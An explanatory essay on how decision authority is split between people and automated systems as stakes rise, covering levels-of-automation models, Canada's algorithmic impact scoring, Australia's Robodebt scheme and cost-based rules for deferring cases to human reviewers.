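# How decision authority is divided between people and automated systems as the stakes rise

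## What is divided when a person and a machine share a decision?

Decision authority consists of the powers to set the goal, choose among the options, act, and veto. A person working alone holds all of them. Once an automated system takes part, someone has to divide them, and fields have done this differently. A driver with satellite navigation picks the destination and can ignore the route. In a hospital, software may sort scans by urgency while a radiologist reads them. In a bank, software rates loan applicants and an officer signs the loans.

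A common rule is that people should keep more control over a decision as its stakes rise. The stakes depend on how severe the decision's effects are, whether anyone can reverse them, how long they last and how many people they reach. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) offers a version of this rule for laboratories that work with AI: delegate routine and reversible actions broadly, and require stronger authorisation for actions that are costly, risky or hard to undo. But "control" covers several powers, and a person can hold some of them without the rest.

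Suppose a baker asks a small bank for 20,000 euros to replace an oven. The bank's board has already set a goal, such as having no more than three loans in a hundred fail. Software gathers the baker's income, debts and repayment record, then analyses them to produce a score that estimates how likely the baker is to default. It proposes an answer by displaying "approve" or "decline" beside the score. A loan officer chooses whether to approve the loan. If the officer approves it, the payment system acts by moving the money, and a manager can still veto the transfer for about an hour afterwards.

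That makes seven parts, and each could have a different holder. By setting the three-in-a-hundred ceiling, the board settles more applications than any one officer will ever see, even though the officer appears to decide. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues treat authority as specific to an action. Permissions to propose, approve, execute and stop are separate, and a job title reveals little about which of them someone has. Their example is an AI "critic" in a team of research programs, which may find a flaw in an experiment but have no power to halt it.

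### From lists of abilities to levels of automation

Early writers asked which tasks people did better and which machines did better. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues published a report on air navigation and traffic control with eleven statements comparing the two. They judged people better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at working quickly, applying force, repeating tasks, calculating, storing information briefly and doing many things at once. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, found that researchers had cited the list throughout the field's sixty years, despite the many rival methods that appeared in that time.

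Read literally, the list implies that we should automate whatever the machine does better. At the bank, the software would do the arithmetic and the officer would exercise judgement. But the comparison goes out of date. Fitts listed reasoning from particular cases as a human strength, yet a modern credit model does this with thousands of past loans. Even a correct comparison of abilities doesn't settle who should make the final decision when the officer disagrees with the score.

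The psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider (1960) came closer to the question of authority in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He imagined a partnership in which people set the goals, frame the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results, while computers do the routine work in between. People would also take over in very improbable situations, for which nobody had written a program. This division was provisional, since people would set the goals "of course, at least in the early years", and Licklider was willing to concede that machines alone might dominate thinking in the distant future.

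Licklider had also tracked his own working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding data, converting it and plotting graphs. He admitted that he tended to choose problems for which this clerical work was feasible. He knew that he had studied only one person, but his finding is relevant to the loan desk because it suggests that whoever does the preparatory work influences the decision, even without the authority to make it.

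Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) supplied the vocabulary that engineers still use. It covers the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. No robot of the time could do a one-off job on the seabed alone, so Sheridan and Verplank studied supervisory control, in which a person gives occasional instructions and watches while a computer handles the details. They wrote a ten-level scale to describe how much the computer handled. The table applies this scale to the baker's loan, following the paraphrase in The Aerospace Corporation's *Key Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2020), a set of workshop slides for engineers.

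| Level | At the loan desk | The officer's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The officer does everything | No automation |
| 2 | The software lists possible answers | In the loop |
| 3 | The software lists answers and suggests one | In the loop |
| 4 | The software selects one answer; the officer carries it out or does not | In the loop |
| 5 | The software selects an answer and pays out if the officer approves | In the loop |
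| 6 | The software selects an answer and pays out unless the officer stops it in time | On the loop |
| 7 | The software pays out, then informs the officer | Out of the loop |
| 8 | The software pays out and informs the officer only on request | Out of the loop |
| 9 | The software pays out and determines what the officer learns | Out of the loop |
| 10 | The software pays out and determines whether the officer learns anything | Out of the loop |

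The right-hand column uses coarser terms that have since become common in law and policy. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and no person can intervene beforehand. These categories overlap slightly, since at level 7 an officer who hears at once might still get the money back.

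The officer has the same knowledge and much the same power to say no at levels 5 and 6, but silence has a different effect. If the officer is ill for a day, a level 5 bank makes no loans, while a level 6 bank makes every loan the software selected. The choice between keeping a person "in the loop" and "on the loop" therefore depends heavily on whether a wrong action or a missed one does more harm, and on whether the person has enough time to object.

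### Four stages, each with its own level

A single number for a whole system doesn't show which parts of the work are automated. One bank might collect every record automatically and leave the decision to the officer, while another has clerks type in the records and lets a formula decide. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore separated four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. The baker's bank would score high on acquisition, analysis and execution, and in the middle on selection, where the software suggests and the officer chooses.

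The model was meant as a design procedure as well as a description. A designer picks a level of automation for each stage, then considers how it would affect the people involved. Effects on people come first because, in the view of Parasuraman and colleagues, automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it, and can add coordination work. The designer asks whether the officer's workload would fall, and whether the officer would still understand the case, keep checking the output, and be able to assess a loan unaided when the software is down. If the answers are bad, the designer changes the levels and asks again.

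A further test, applied only after that, covers how reliable the automation is and what a wrong outcome costs. Risk here is the cost of an error multiplied by its probability. If the software wrongly approves one application in fifty and the bank loses the whole sum each time, the expected loss on a 500-euro overdraft is 10 euros per decision, less than an officer's time is worth. On a 500,000-euro mortgage it is 10,000 euros.

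Using air traffic control as their main example, Parasuraman and colleagues accepted high automation of information gathering and analysis, provided it proved reliable. They also accepted high automation of the choice itself where the risk was low, but argued that where the risk was high, the computer should only suggest an option to the controller. If designers automated a high-risk choice anyway, they should leave part of the execution to the controller, who would then have a last chance to review the decision before it took effect. Parasuraman and colleagues made an exception for emergencies that leave a person no time to respond.

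This is narrower than the common rule. High stakes limit how far a machine may choose, but the machine may still collect and interpret everything the person will choose from.

An experiment in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) gives some idea of how the stages affect people. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule and had to diagnose and repair its faults. One group worked by hand, a second received an automatic diagnosis, a third received a diagnosis and a list of remedies, and a fourth had software that carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed it. Automated help improved performance and lowered the workload. But when the aid failed and the students had to work by hand again, the fourth group had difficulty.

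That group was in the loop by the definition above, since nothing happened without a student's confirmation. Manzey and colleagues use "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity" to mean a person's loss of skill and of awareness of the situation. Because "human in the loop" describes an arrangement rather than a state of mind, a person can be in the loop and still have this unfamiliarity. The participants were students doing an unfamiliar task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professionals.

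### Formal and real authority

Economists distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, which is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds the right. A person who approves everything and decides little has formal authority but little real authority. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) modelled how the two separate in a firm where a boss has the right to decide and a subordinate suggests projects.

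Each of them can spend effort on finding out which project is best. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed boss picks her own favourite. A boss who has learned nothing accepts the informed subordinate's proposal, because a blind pick of her own could turn out worse. If neither knows anything, nothing goes ahead. The boss's expected payoff is

*u* = *E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·*α*·*B* − *g*(*E*)

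where *B* is the value to her of her best project, *α* is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and *g*(*E*) is what it costs her to become informed.

Suppose the loan officer is the boss and the scoring software is the subordinate. The officer looks into one file in ten thoroughly enough to form a view, and the software has a usable answer for nine in ten. Out of a hundred files, the officer signs decisions on ninety-one but settles only ten of them by their own judgement. The software's proposal settles the other eighty-one, and nine files remain undecided.

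Differentiating the payoff shows that the officer should stop checking when the burden of a little more checking, *g*′(*E*), equals *B*(1 − *eα*). Higher stakes raise *B* and justify more checking, which matches the common rule. Better software raises *e* and *α* and justifies less. If both go from 0.9 to 0.98, the bracket shrinks from 0.19 to about 0.04, and the stakes would have to rise nearly fivefold to restore the old amount of checking. A careful officer with good software will therefore drift toward signing with less checking, even without automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence indicates it is wrong.

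The analogy has limits. In the basic model, the subordinate's favourite project always brings the boss some gain, but a bad loan can lose the bank everything it lent, so the formula understates the case for checking where errors are ruinous. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate is also a person with private interests who shows more initiative when nobody can overrule him, which isn't true of scoring software. The software's *α* falls below one for other reasons. For example, its makers built it to predict repayment, while the bank also wants to keep the town's shops open.

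The conditions that move real authority downward do carry over. Overload is one, since a boss with too many matters under her has little time to learn about any of them. Urgency is another. Aghion and Tirole mention outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only when the finished document arrives and by then can usually do little except accept it.

A loan officer who reviews ninety files a day, with about five minutes for each, is in a similar position. The screen shows a name, a score and a recommended answer. Agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing requires a written justification. This is formally level 5, with a human in the loop, but in effect the machine has made the decision. According to Zheng and colleagues, such an approval would be substantive if the person could inspect the relevant evidence and any objections to the proposal, ask for further checks, and actually override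 the recommendation or pass it upward. Without these powers, the checkpoint risks becoming "ceremonial", and the person may take the blame for outcomes they could not meaningfully control.

### Objections to the levels

The ten levels form a single scale, so giving the machine more authority appears to mean giving the person less. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, who study teamwork between people and robots, object that joint work seldom works that way, because each side depends on the other for things it cannot supply itself. The officer cannot compare the baker with forty thousand earlier borrowers, and the software has no record that the bakery's main competitor closed last week. To work well together, the officer must be able to see which figures drove the score, and the software must be able to accept a correction. A level number doesn't show whether either is possible.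 They think a designer should start with these dependencies and divide the work accordingly.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, challenges the single scale more directly by replacing it with two, one for the degree of automation and one for the degree of human control. The goal is a design that is high on both. An example would be a loan system that does all the arithmetic immediately and redoes it whenever the loan officer changes an assumption. This correction is useful, but it fits some decisions better than others. When a machine must act within a fraction of a second, nobody can control that particular act, so any human control has to be exercised beforehand, through the settings.

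The levels are a convenient shorthand for who does what, but they are a weak guide to how well the arrangement will work in practice. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, ask why design guidance still relies on a model "of questionable predictive value", and doubt that the existing performance data can support design decisions in complex workplaces. Laboratory results partly support their criticism. Several studies found that a medium degree of automation best preserves awareness and skill. But in an earlier experiment that Manzey and colleagues review, people whose software acted unless they vetoed it coped better after a breakdown than people whose software only recommended actions, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. Time pressure differed between the groups, so the result is hard to interpret.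 Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

Sheridan also doubted that a person should always have the last word, a principle many people read into the scale. Slides from The Aerospace Corporation adapt his 2002 list, which pairs popular maxims of human-centred automation with his reservations. One maxim is to keep the operator as final authority. His reservation is that this can be less safe, because in many systems the person is the part that does not deserve trust. Another entry gives a physical reason, which is that people can handle only control tasks with a bandwidth below one hertz, roughly one cycle of correction per second. Banks may limit an officer's authority for a different reason, because the officer may be careless or a friend of the applicant. The officer still makes the choice, but the bank can have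 its software veto a payment the officer has approved.

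## What makes one decision more significant than another?

A bank can compare a 500-euro overdraft with a 500,000-euro mortgage by the sums involved, but few decisions can be compared in a single unit. Comparing a refused visa with a late pension means asking several questions about the consequences of each, and the answers may support different rankings.

Severity is how bad the outcome is for a person it affects. It depends on the person as well as the amount, since a loss of 500 euros may annoy one borrower and cause another to lose their flat. Duration and reach vary separately. A power cut can affect a million people for an hour, while a failed eye operation affects one person for life.

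Reversibility is hard to judge because undoing a decision may not undo its effects. If the bank wrongly refuses the baker's loan in March, it can approve the loan in June, but by then the old oven may have failed and the customers may have gone elsewhere. Reversal also depends on someone noticing the error and having the time and knowledge to contest it.

Effects on rights need separate treatment because a wrong can be serious even when it does little material harm. If an electoral office removes one voter from the register by mistake, the election result will almost certainly be the same and the voter will lose no money, but the office will have wrongly denied that person a vote.

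A decision's significance depends on how much the options differ, which can be very little even when the subject is grave. A patient choosing between two equally skilled surgeons faces a serious operation, but little depends on the choice.

### Difficulty, uncertainty and urgency

A decision can be significant without being hard, though people often call a decision big when they mean that it is hard. Ordering everyone out of a burning theatre is a grave decision but an easy one. Choosing between two nearly identical whites for a kitchen wall can take a whole weekend because the options are so close that little depends on the choice.

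Uncertainty depends on how well anyone can predict the outcome. Nobody can predict the coin toss that decides which football team kicks off, but the result hardly matters. A demolition crew knows what will happen to the house. Urgency depends on how soon someone must decide. A driver has a couple of seconds to pick a queue at a toll booth, while a government can spend thirty years choosing a burial site for nuclear waste that will stay dangerous for many thousands of years.

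The common rule that human control should grow with the stakes is easy to misapply if people confuse a decision's significance with its difficulty or urgency. Difficulty affects whether the person or the machine is more likely to be right, and urgency affects whether the person has time to answer. Significance is only how bad a mistake would be. When a loan desk calculates expected loss, for example, significance is the cost of an error, which is separate from its probability. A decision could therefore be extremely significant even if software gets it right almost every time.

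### Canada's score

Canada's federal government converts the dimensions of a decision's significance into a score that determines how much a person must be involved. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in effect since 2019, a department must assess the impact of any software that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The underlying principle is procedural fairness, which applies whether or not a computer is involved. Under the directive's definition, the law requires more procedural fairness as a decision's significance and its impact on rights increase.

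The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire. In the May 2026 version, 65 questions about risk produce a raw impact score of up to 169 points. Another 41 questions give up to 77 points for mitigation, such as consulting the people affected, keeping an audit trail and checking the data for bias. The score as a percentage of its maximum determines which of four levels the system falls into.

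| Level | Share of maximum score | Typical effects of the decision | Who decides each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 to 25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | Software may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | 26 to 50% | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | Software may decide without direct human involvement |
| III | 51 to 75% | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | A person must make the final decision |
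| IV | 76 to 100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A person must make the final decision |

The last column follows the directive's 2023 text. The revisions proposed in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept the dividing line between Levels II and III and added that people can override the software at every level. The government amended the directive in June 2025. The government's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing and monitoring among the main changes.

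Human control over the system as a whole also rises with the level. In the 2023 text, a Level I system needs no outside review, Levels II and III need at least one expert reviewer, and Level IV needs two. Before a Level III system operates, the department's most senior official must approve it. A Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board. These people decide whether the system can be used at all, without seeing individual cases.

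A system with a raw score of 90 out of 169 (53 per cent) falls in Level III, where a person must make the final decisions. If the department has also earned 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over the 80 per cent threshold, it may deduct 15 per cent from the raw score. This gives a "current score" of 76.5, or 45 per cent. If the bands apply to the current score, as the scoring rules imply, the system drops to Level II and may decide alone. The same deduction would move any system with a raw score from 87 to 99 down to Level II.

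One argument for the deduction is that decisions need less checking when good data and testing make errors less likely and a working appeals process makes them easier to reverse. But a department also earns mitigation points for consulting its own legal and communications staff, which does nothing for a person whom the software wrongly refuses. The deduction also applies in full at a single threshold, so the department must put a person in charge of every final decision if it has 61 mitigation points but not if it has 62.

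A larger problem is that the raw score measures much more than significance. Questions about impact carry at most 52 of the 169 points, while questions about data, such as its security classification and who collected it, carry up to 55. The type of decision adds at most 8. A system with the maximum for impact and type of decision, and nothing elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36 per cent. That would place it at Level II, where the software can decide alone. The example is extreme, since real systems would pick up points elsewhere, but it shows that a grave decision can score low if the software is simple and the data raise few concerns. In terms of the loan desk example, the score mixes how much harm an error would do with how likely the error is.

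That mixture may be sensible for deciding how closely to supervise a system, since both factors matter, but it is a poor measure of the stakes themselves. The scale also depends on choices that officials keep revising. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the team in charge calls the assessment a work in progress and has changed its criteria, requirements and scoring over the years.

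### Scoring a real system

In one published example, a faulty payroll system called Phoenix had left thousands of Canada's civil servants with unresolved pay problems, and the government wanted an AI assistant to help staff clear the backlog. The assistant gathers the facts of a case, compares them with pay rules and recommends what to do. A compensation agent then reviews the recommendation and decides. The assistant's first cases were more than a year old and concerned people temporarily filling a higher post.

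Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, which used an older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool, gave this system a raw score of 54 out of 126 and a mitigation score of 38 out of 46. The mitigation score was high enough to qualify for a deduction, which brought the current score to 46. The system was at Level II with or without the deduction, so the directive would have let the software decide alone. The department still kept the agents in charge, which suggests that the levels set a minimum for human involvement.

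The individual answers reveal more than the total. The department rated the effects as probably reversible, for two points, and brief, for one. It rated the impact on people's economic interests as "little to no", although the decisions concern their wages, and cited efficiency and cost savings in its explanation. It rated the impact on health and well-being as moderate, but the explanation is about the agents, who would have less tedious work and might stay longer in the job. These two answers barely mention the civil servants still waiting for correct pay.

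The department that wants the system also fills in the questionnaire, so the result depends on whose interests the department considers, and a score given to the nearest point can hide this. The scores may still have been right, since an agent can amend a wrong transaction and the assistant might well shorten the wait.

### When small decisions add up

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how many modest decisions can add up to a disaster. From 2015, the government compared the annual incomes in its tax records with the fortnightly incomes people had reported while claiming benefits. If the two did not appear to match and the person supplied no other evidence, software spread the annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt.

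A person might earn 26,000 Australian dollars between July and December, then lose their job and claim benefits until June, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads the earnings over the year's 26 fortnights, at 1,000 dollars each. The person then appears to have hidden income for half the year, and owes the government money despite having reported truthfully.

In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone, and about a week later it conceded in court that a debt calculated that way had no legal basis. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. In 2023 a royal commission reported that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

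The claims averaged about 4,100 dollars per person. An official might rate such a claim as moderate and reversible, since the government can refund money. But the effect was much worse for many recipients, who were poor enough to have needed benefits. The commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after learning that the government was claiming debts from them. Part of the error, then, was judging the severity of a claim by its amount.

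The significance of decisions also depends on how their errors are connected. If 100,000 decisions each have an independent 1 per cent chance of error, about 1,000 will be wrong, and the number will rarely be far from that. If all 100,000 instead depend on one rule that has a 1 per cent chance of being unlawful, the expected number of wrong decisions is still 1,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 100,000. If it is 100,000, the appeals offices cannot cope, and people who doubt their own records will find that all their neighbours have received official letters saying the same thing.

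Connected errors also change where human judgement is most useful. An officer who checks cases one by one can catch isolated mistakes, but may apply a bad rule as consistently as the software does. The most significant decision in Robodebt was to treat averaged income as proof of a debt. Officials made that decision once, for the whole scheme, and any assessment that looked only at single debts would have missed it. One competent lawyer reviewing the rule beforehand could have protected everyone.

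Canada's approach has an advantage here because a department assesses a whole system before using it, but it treats the number of people affected oddly. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) include a question about the proportion of clients to whom the department will apply the system. A system that covers all of a programme's 200 clients falls in the highest bracket, while one that covers 400,000 of two million clients, or a fifth, falls in the lowest. In its advice on updating an assessment, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat does give volume as a reason to review it more often.

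A system like Robodebt might also have escaped assessment altogether in Canada. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* exempts systems that only automate calculations or apply straightforward legal criteria. Averaging someone's income is a calculation, so an official who believed it was lawful could have thought the system exempt. A more careful official would have noticed that the averaging replaced a judgement about what the person had actually earned, which brings the system within the directive.

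### When an early step settles a later one

A decision can also look minor because it comes before the final one. If 400 people apply for a job and software picks 20 of them to interview, the manager who makes the final choice rejects only 19 people. The software has already rejected the other 380, and the manager's choice can't change that, however careful it is.

One way to judge a step that affects a later outcome is by how much it changes the probability of that outcome. A filter that raises a person's chance of wrongful refusal by ten percentage points is roughly a tenth as significant as the refusal itself. If nobody reopens the cases the filter rejects, a wrongful rejection is as significant as the refusal. The same reasoning applies to software agents that take long sequences of actions.

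A later check can make an early decision less significant, as in Canada's visitor-visa system. According to *Uses of technology across the department*, from the federal immigration department (IRCC), software automatically approves the eligibility of routine applications from overseas. An officer then assesses whether the person is admissible and makes the final decision. IRCC put the system at Level II, and its account of the safeguards says officers can overturn the eligibility finding, so they can still correct a mistaken approval.

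Even setting the order of a queue can be a significant decision, because for someone short of money, a long enough wait can do the same harm as a refusal. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave 30 points, or Level I, to a system that prioritises a backlog of employment-insurance recalculations. No one loses a claim by being placed further down, and officers go ahead with a recalculation if the client enquires about the file, but this safeguard works only for people who know to ask.

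The Canadian guide applies the directive to early steps (triage, scores, summaries and résumé filters) even when an officer makes the final decision. At Levels III and IV, the 2023 text requires specific points for human intervention during the process as well as a final human decision. If a department places the first of these points after the filter, the officer has full authority over the remaining cases but none over the people the software has already removed.

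## When do higher stakes justify paying for human judgement?

A bank could have an officer review every decision its software makes, but reviews cost money and officers make mistakes too. Let *s* be the cost of a wrong decision and *c* the cost of a review. Let *m* be the probability that the machine gets a particular case wrong, and *h* the probability that the reviewer would.

If the machine decides, the expected cost is *m*·*s*. If the machine refers the case, so that the reviewer decides instead, the expected cost is *h*·*s* + *c*. Referral is cheaper when

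*m*·*s* > *h*·*s* + *c*

Subtracting *h*·*s* from both sides and dividing by *s* gives

*m* − *h* > *c*/*s*

The left side is how much more likely the machine is to be wrong than the person. The right side is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a mistake.

Suppose a review costs 5 euros and the reviewer errs 2 per cent of the time. If a mistake costs 100 euros, *c*/*s* is 5 per cent, so the bank should refer a case when *m* exceeds 7 per cent. If a mistake costs 10,000 euros, *c*/*s* is 0.05 per cent, so the threshold falls to 2.05 per cent. The table adds the expected costs, in euros, for two cases.

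| Cost of a mistake | Refer when *m* exceeds | Machine errs 5% of the time: machine / reviewer | Machine errs 1% of the time: machine / reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 5 / 7 | 1 / 7 |
| 10,000 | 2.05% | 500 / 205 | 100 / 205 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0005% | 50,000 / 20,005 | 10,000 / 20,005 |

Higher stakes make the review worth its price in the 5 per cent case, but never in the 1 per cent case. The threshold approaches the reviewer's error rate but can't fall below it, so the rule never justifies giving a case to someone who errs more than the machine. The loss from doing so grows with the stakes, from 6 euros in the top row to about 10,000 in the bottom one. Multiplying the probability of a machine's error by its cost doesn't show this, because that test leaves out *h*.

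Both error rates should be those for the individual case, because software that matches the average expert overall may still do much worse on some kinds of case. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proves that if people do better than the software on any such kind of case, referring some cases to people beats full automation, leaving aside the cost of reviews.

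### From rejecting a case to choosing who decides

Part of this rule appears in C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which dealt with pattern-recognition systems that could decline to classify an input. Chow's model assigns one penalty to an error and another to a rejection, and the system should reject an input whenever the expected penalty for answering is higher than the penalty for rejecting. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty for a rejection is a fifth of the penalty for an error. The system answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80 per cent, "no" when it is below 20 per cent, and rejects everything in between.

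Chow's rule has no separate term for the person who receives the rejected case. This doesn't matter if the person is equally reliable on every case, because *h* is then constant and can be included in the price of rejection. The 100-euro example above is then Chow's rule with a rejection price of 7 euros.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) pointed out in *Predict Responsibly* that people are rarely equally reliable in every case. They imagined software that detects melanoma but does badly on tumours without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass these to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the software should make the diagnosis despite its uncertainty. In their alternative, called "learning to defer", designers train the software on the decision-maker's record as well as the correct answers, so that it learns whether it or the decision-maker is more likely to be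 right.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that when all errors are equally serious, the best policy is to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the software to be right. They also allow for a fee for each consultation, which gives the referral rule above. They suggest that software with limited capacity should learn the cases the expert finds hard and neglect those the expert will handle anyway.

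Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that training software to neglect cases meant for an expert makes the system fragile, because the software will do badly on those cases if the expert is away and it has to decide. I think a hospital's night shift is the obvious place for this problem to occur. The higher the stakes, the stronger the reason to keep the software competent on every case.

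### Unequal errors and too few reviewers

Many decisions can go wrong in two ways that do not cost the same. Suppose approving a fraudulent card payment costs a bank 1,000 euros and blocking an honest one costs 50. A review costs 5 euros, and reviewers miss 10 per cent of frauds and block 4 per cent of honest payments. If the software puts the probability of fraud at *p*, the expected costs are:

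- approve: 1,000*p*
- block: 50(1 − *p*)
- refer: 100*p* + 2(1 − *p*) + 5

Referral is the cheapest of these when *p* is between about 0.8 and 29 per cent. The software should approve the payment below that range and block it above.

If a missed fraud costs 10,000 euros instead, the range becomes roughly 0.08 to 4.1 per cent. The bank should now refer some payments it used to approve automatically. But it should also block many it used to refer, because a reviewer might wrongly clear them and a block costs only 50 euros. Higher stakes can therefore favour an automatic safe action over a human decision when one error is much worse than the other.

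The rule changes again when reviewers are scarce. Okati and colleagues proved that if people can take only a fixed share of the cases, they should take those where the machine's expected loss exceeds the human's by the most. If a mistake in a given case costs *s*, and the machine and the human err at rates *m* and *h*, this gap is *s*(*m* − *h*). For example, a reviewer may have time for only one of two files. On the first, a mistake costs 100,000 euros, the machine errs 2.1 per cent of the time and the reviewer 2 per cent, so a review saves 100 euros on average. On the second, a mistake costs 5,000 euros, the machine errs 12 per cent of the time and the reviewer 2 per cent, so a review saves 500 euros on average. The reviewer should take the second file, although its stakes are a twentieth of the first's.

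Alves and colleagues designed a system for assigning cases to reviewers when some errors cost more than others and each reviewer has a limited workload. It estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right about each case, then assigns all the cases at once. In simulated fraud checks with nine artificial analysts, it cut the cost of errors by 8.4 per cent on average, though real analysts might be harder to predict.

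Workload also affects *h*. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses a curve from breast-cancer screening in which radiologists' recall, the share of cancers they find, falls from 78 to 66 per cent over 100 consecutive readings. Software that finds 72 per cent should refer cases to them early in the session and keep cases by the end. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) presents a system that tracks the expert's recent record and adjusts its referrals. The tests used simulated experts, but the paper cites a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared about 83 per cent of healthy cases in the early morning and 72 per cent in the late morning. A hospital that refers every scan because the stakes are high may tire its radiologists so much that the referrals no longer help.

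### When nobody knows the machine's error rate

Using the rule requires an estimate of *m*, which usually comes from the machine's past performance or its own confidence, and either can be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate.

The problem is worst in unfamiliar conditions. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons for a machine to abstain. One is ambiguity, where it cannot reliably tell the possible answers apart. The other is novelty, where a case differs too much from the training data for past performance to be a guide. A bank can guard against novelty with a separate filter that compares each application with earlier ones before the scoring software processes it.

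In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested what happens to referral when conditions change. They used about 101,000 photographs of the back of the eye, some 3 per cent of which showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Two of their systems had learned from training examples when to refer an image. Five others estimated their own uncertainty and referred any image for which it exceeded a threshold.

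On ordinary test images, one of the learned systems had adopted a poor shortcut of referring mostly diseased eyes, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. When Wundram and Baumgartner added visual noise, it consistently referred images it had classified correctly and kept those it had misclassified. Some of the uncertainty-based systems handled the noise better, although they were generally overconfident. On photographs from a camera that was absent from the training data, every system classified so badly that the researchers saw no point in testing referral. A clinic that changes cameras would do better to treat the change itself as a warning than to rely on the software to catch its own errors.

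The risk that conditions have changed unnoticed is a good argument for more human authority at high stakes. Suppose a bank's machine errs 1 per cent of the time in familiar conditions and 20 per cent in unfamiliar ones, and there is a 10 per cent chance that conditions are now unfamiliar. Its expected error rate is 2.9 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a human reviewer in either condition. If an error loses the full amount, review saves an average of 0.90 euros on a 100-euro decision and 90 euros on a 10,000-euro one. If a review costs more than 0.90 euros but less than 90, the bank should leave the smaller decision to the machine and refer the larger one to the reviewer.

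The argument depends on the person coping better than the machine with unfamiliar conditions. If the reviewer's error rate also rises in those conditions, to 15 per cent, it averages 3.3 per cent and the machine should keep both decisions. People often have an advantage here, since they can telephone the applicant or notice that a form is in the wrong language, but a designer has to check that this holds for the particular job.

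Ignorance of *m* can also be temporary. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting an AI system's authority continuously as evidence about it accumulates. Higher stakes require more evidence. If the true error rate were 7 per cent, 42 correct decisions in a row would occur less than one time in twenty, so such a run is fair evidence that the rate is lower. Equally strong evidence that the rate is below 2.05 per cent requires 145 correct decisions in a row. Either run is evidence only about performance under the conditions in which the decisions were made.

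### When both get the same cases wrong

A reviewer with a low average error rate may still be poor at the cases the machine refers. If a reviewer errs on 2 per cent of all files but 10 per cent of the difficult ones, and the machine errs on 9 per cent of the difficult ones, then referring the difficult files increases errors, even though the reviewer's average makes referral look worthwhile.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses "opportunity" for the cases that the machine gets wrong and the person gets right, and "risk" for the reverse. Suppose the machine and the person each get 50 of the same 1,000 cases wrong. If their errors are independent, they will share only two or three, and referring just the opportunity cases to the person could correct the other 47 or so. If they share 45, it could correct only five. Referring all 1,000 cases would then correct five errors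 but introduce five others, and would require 1,000 reviews.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and language models tend to err on the same cases, strongly in forecasting questions and more weakly in a set of social-science studies. It also tested prompts meant to make the models' errors differ from people's, for example by asking a model to reason against the human view. Only one of twelve combinations of prompt and task produced errors that tended to fall on different cases.

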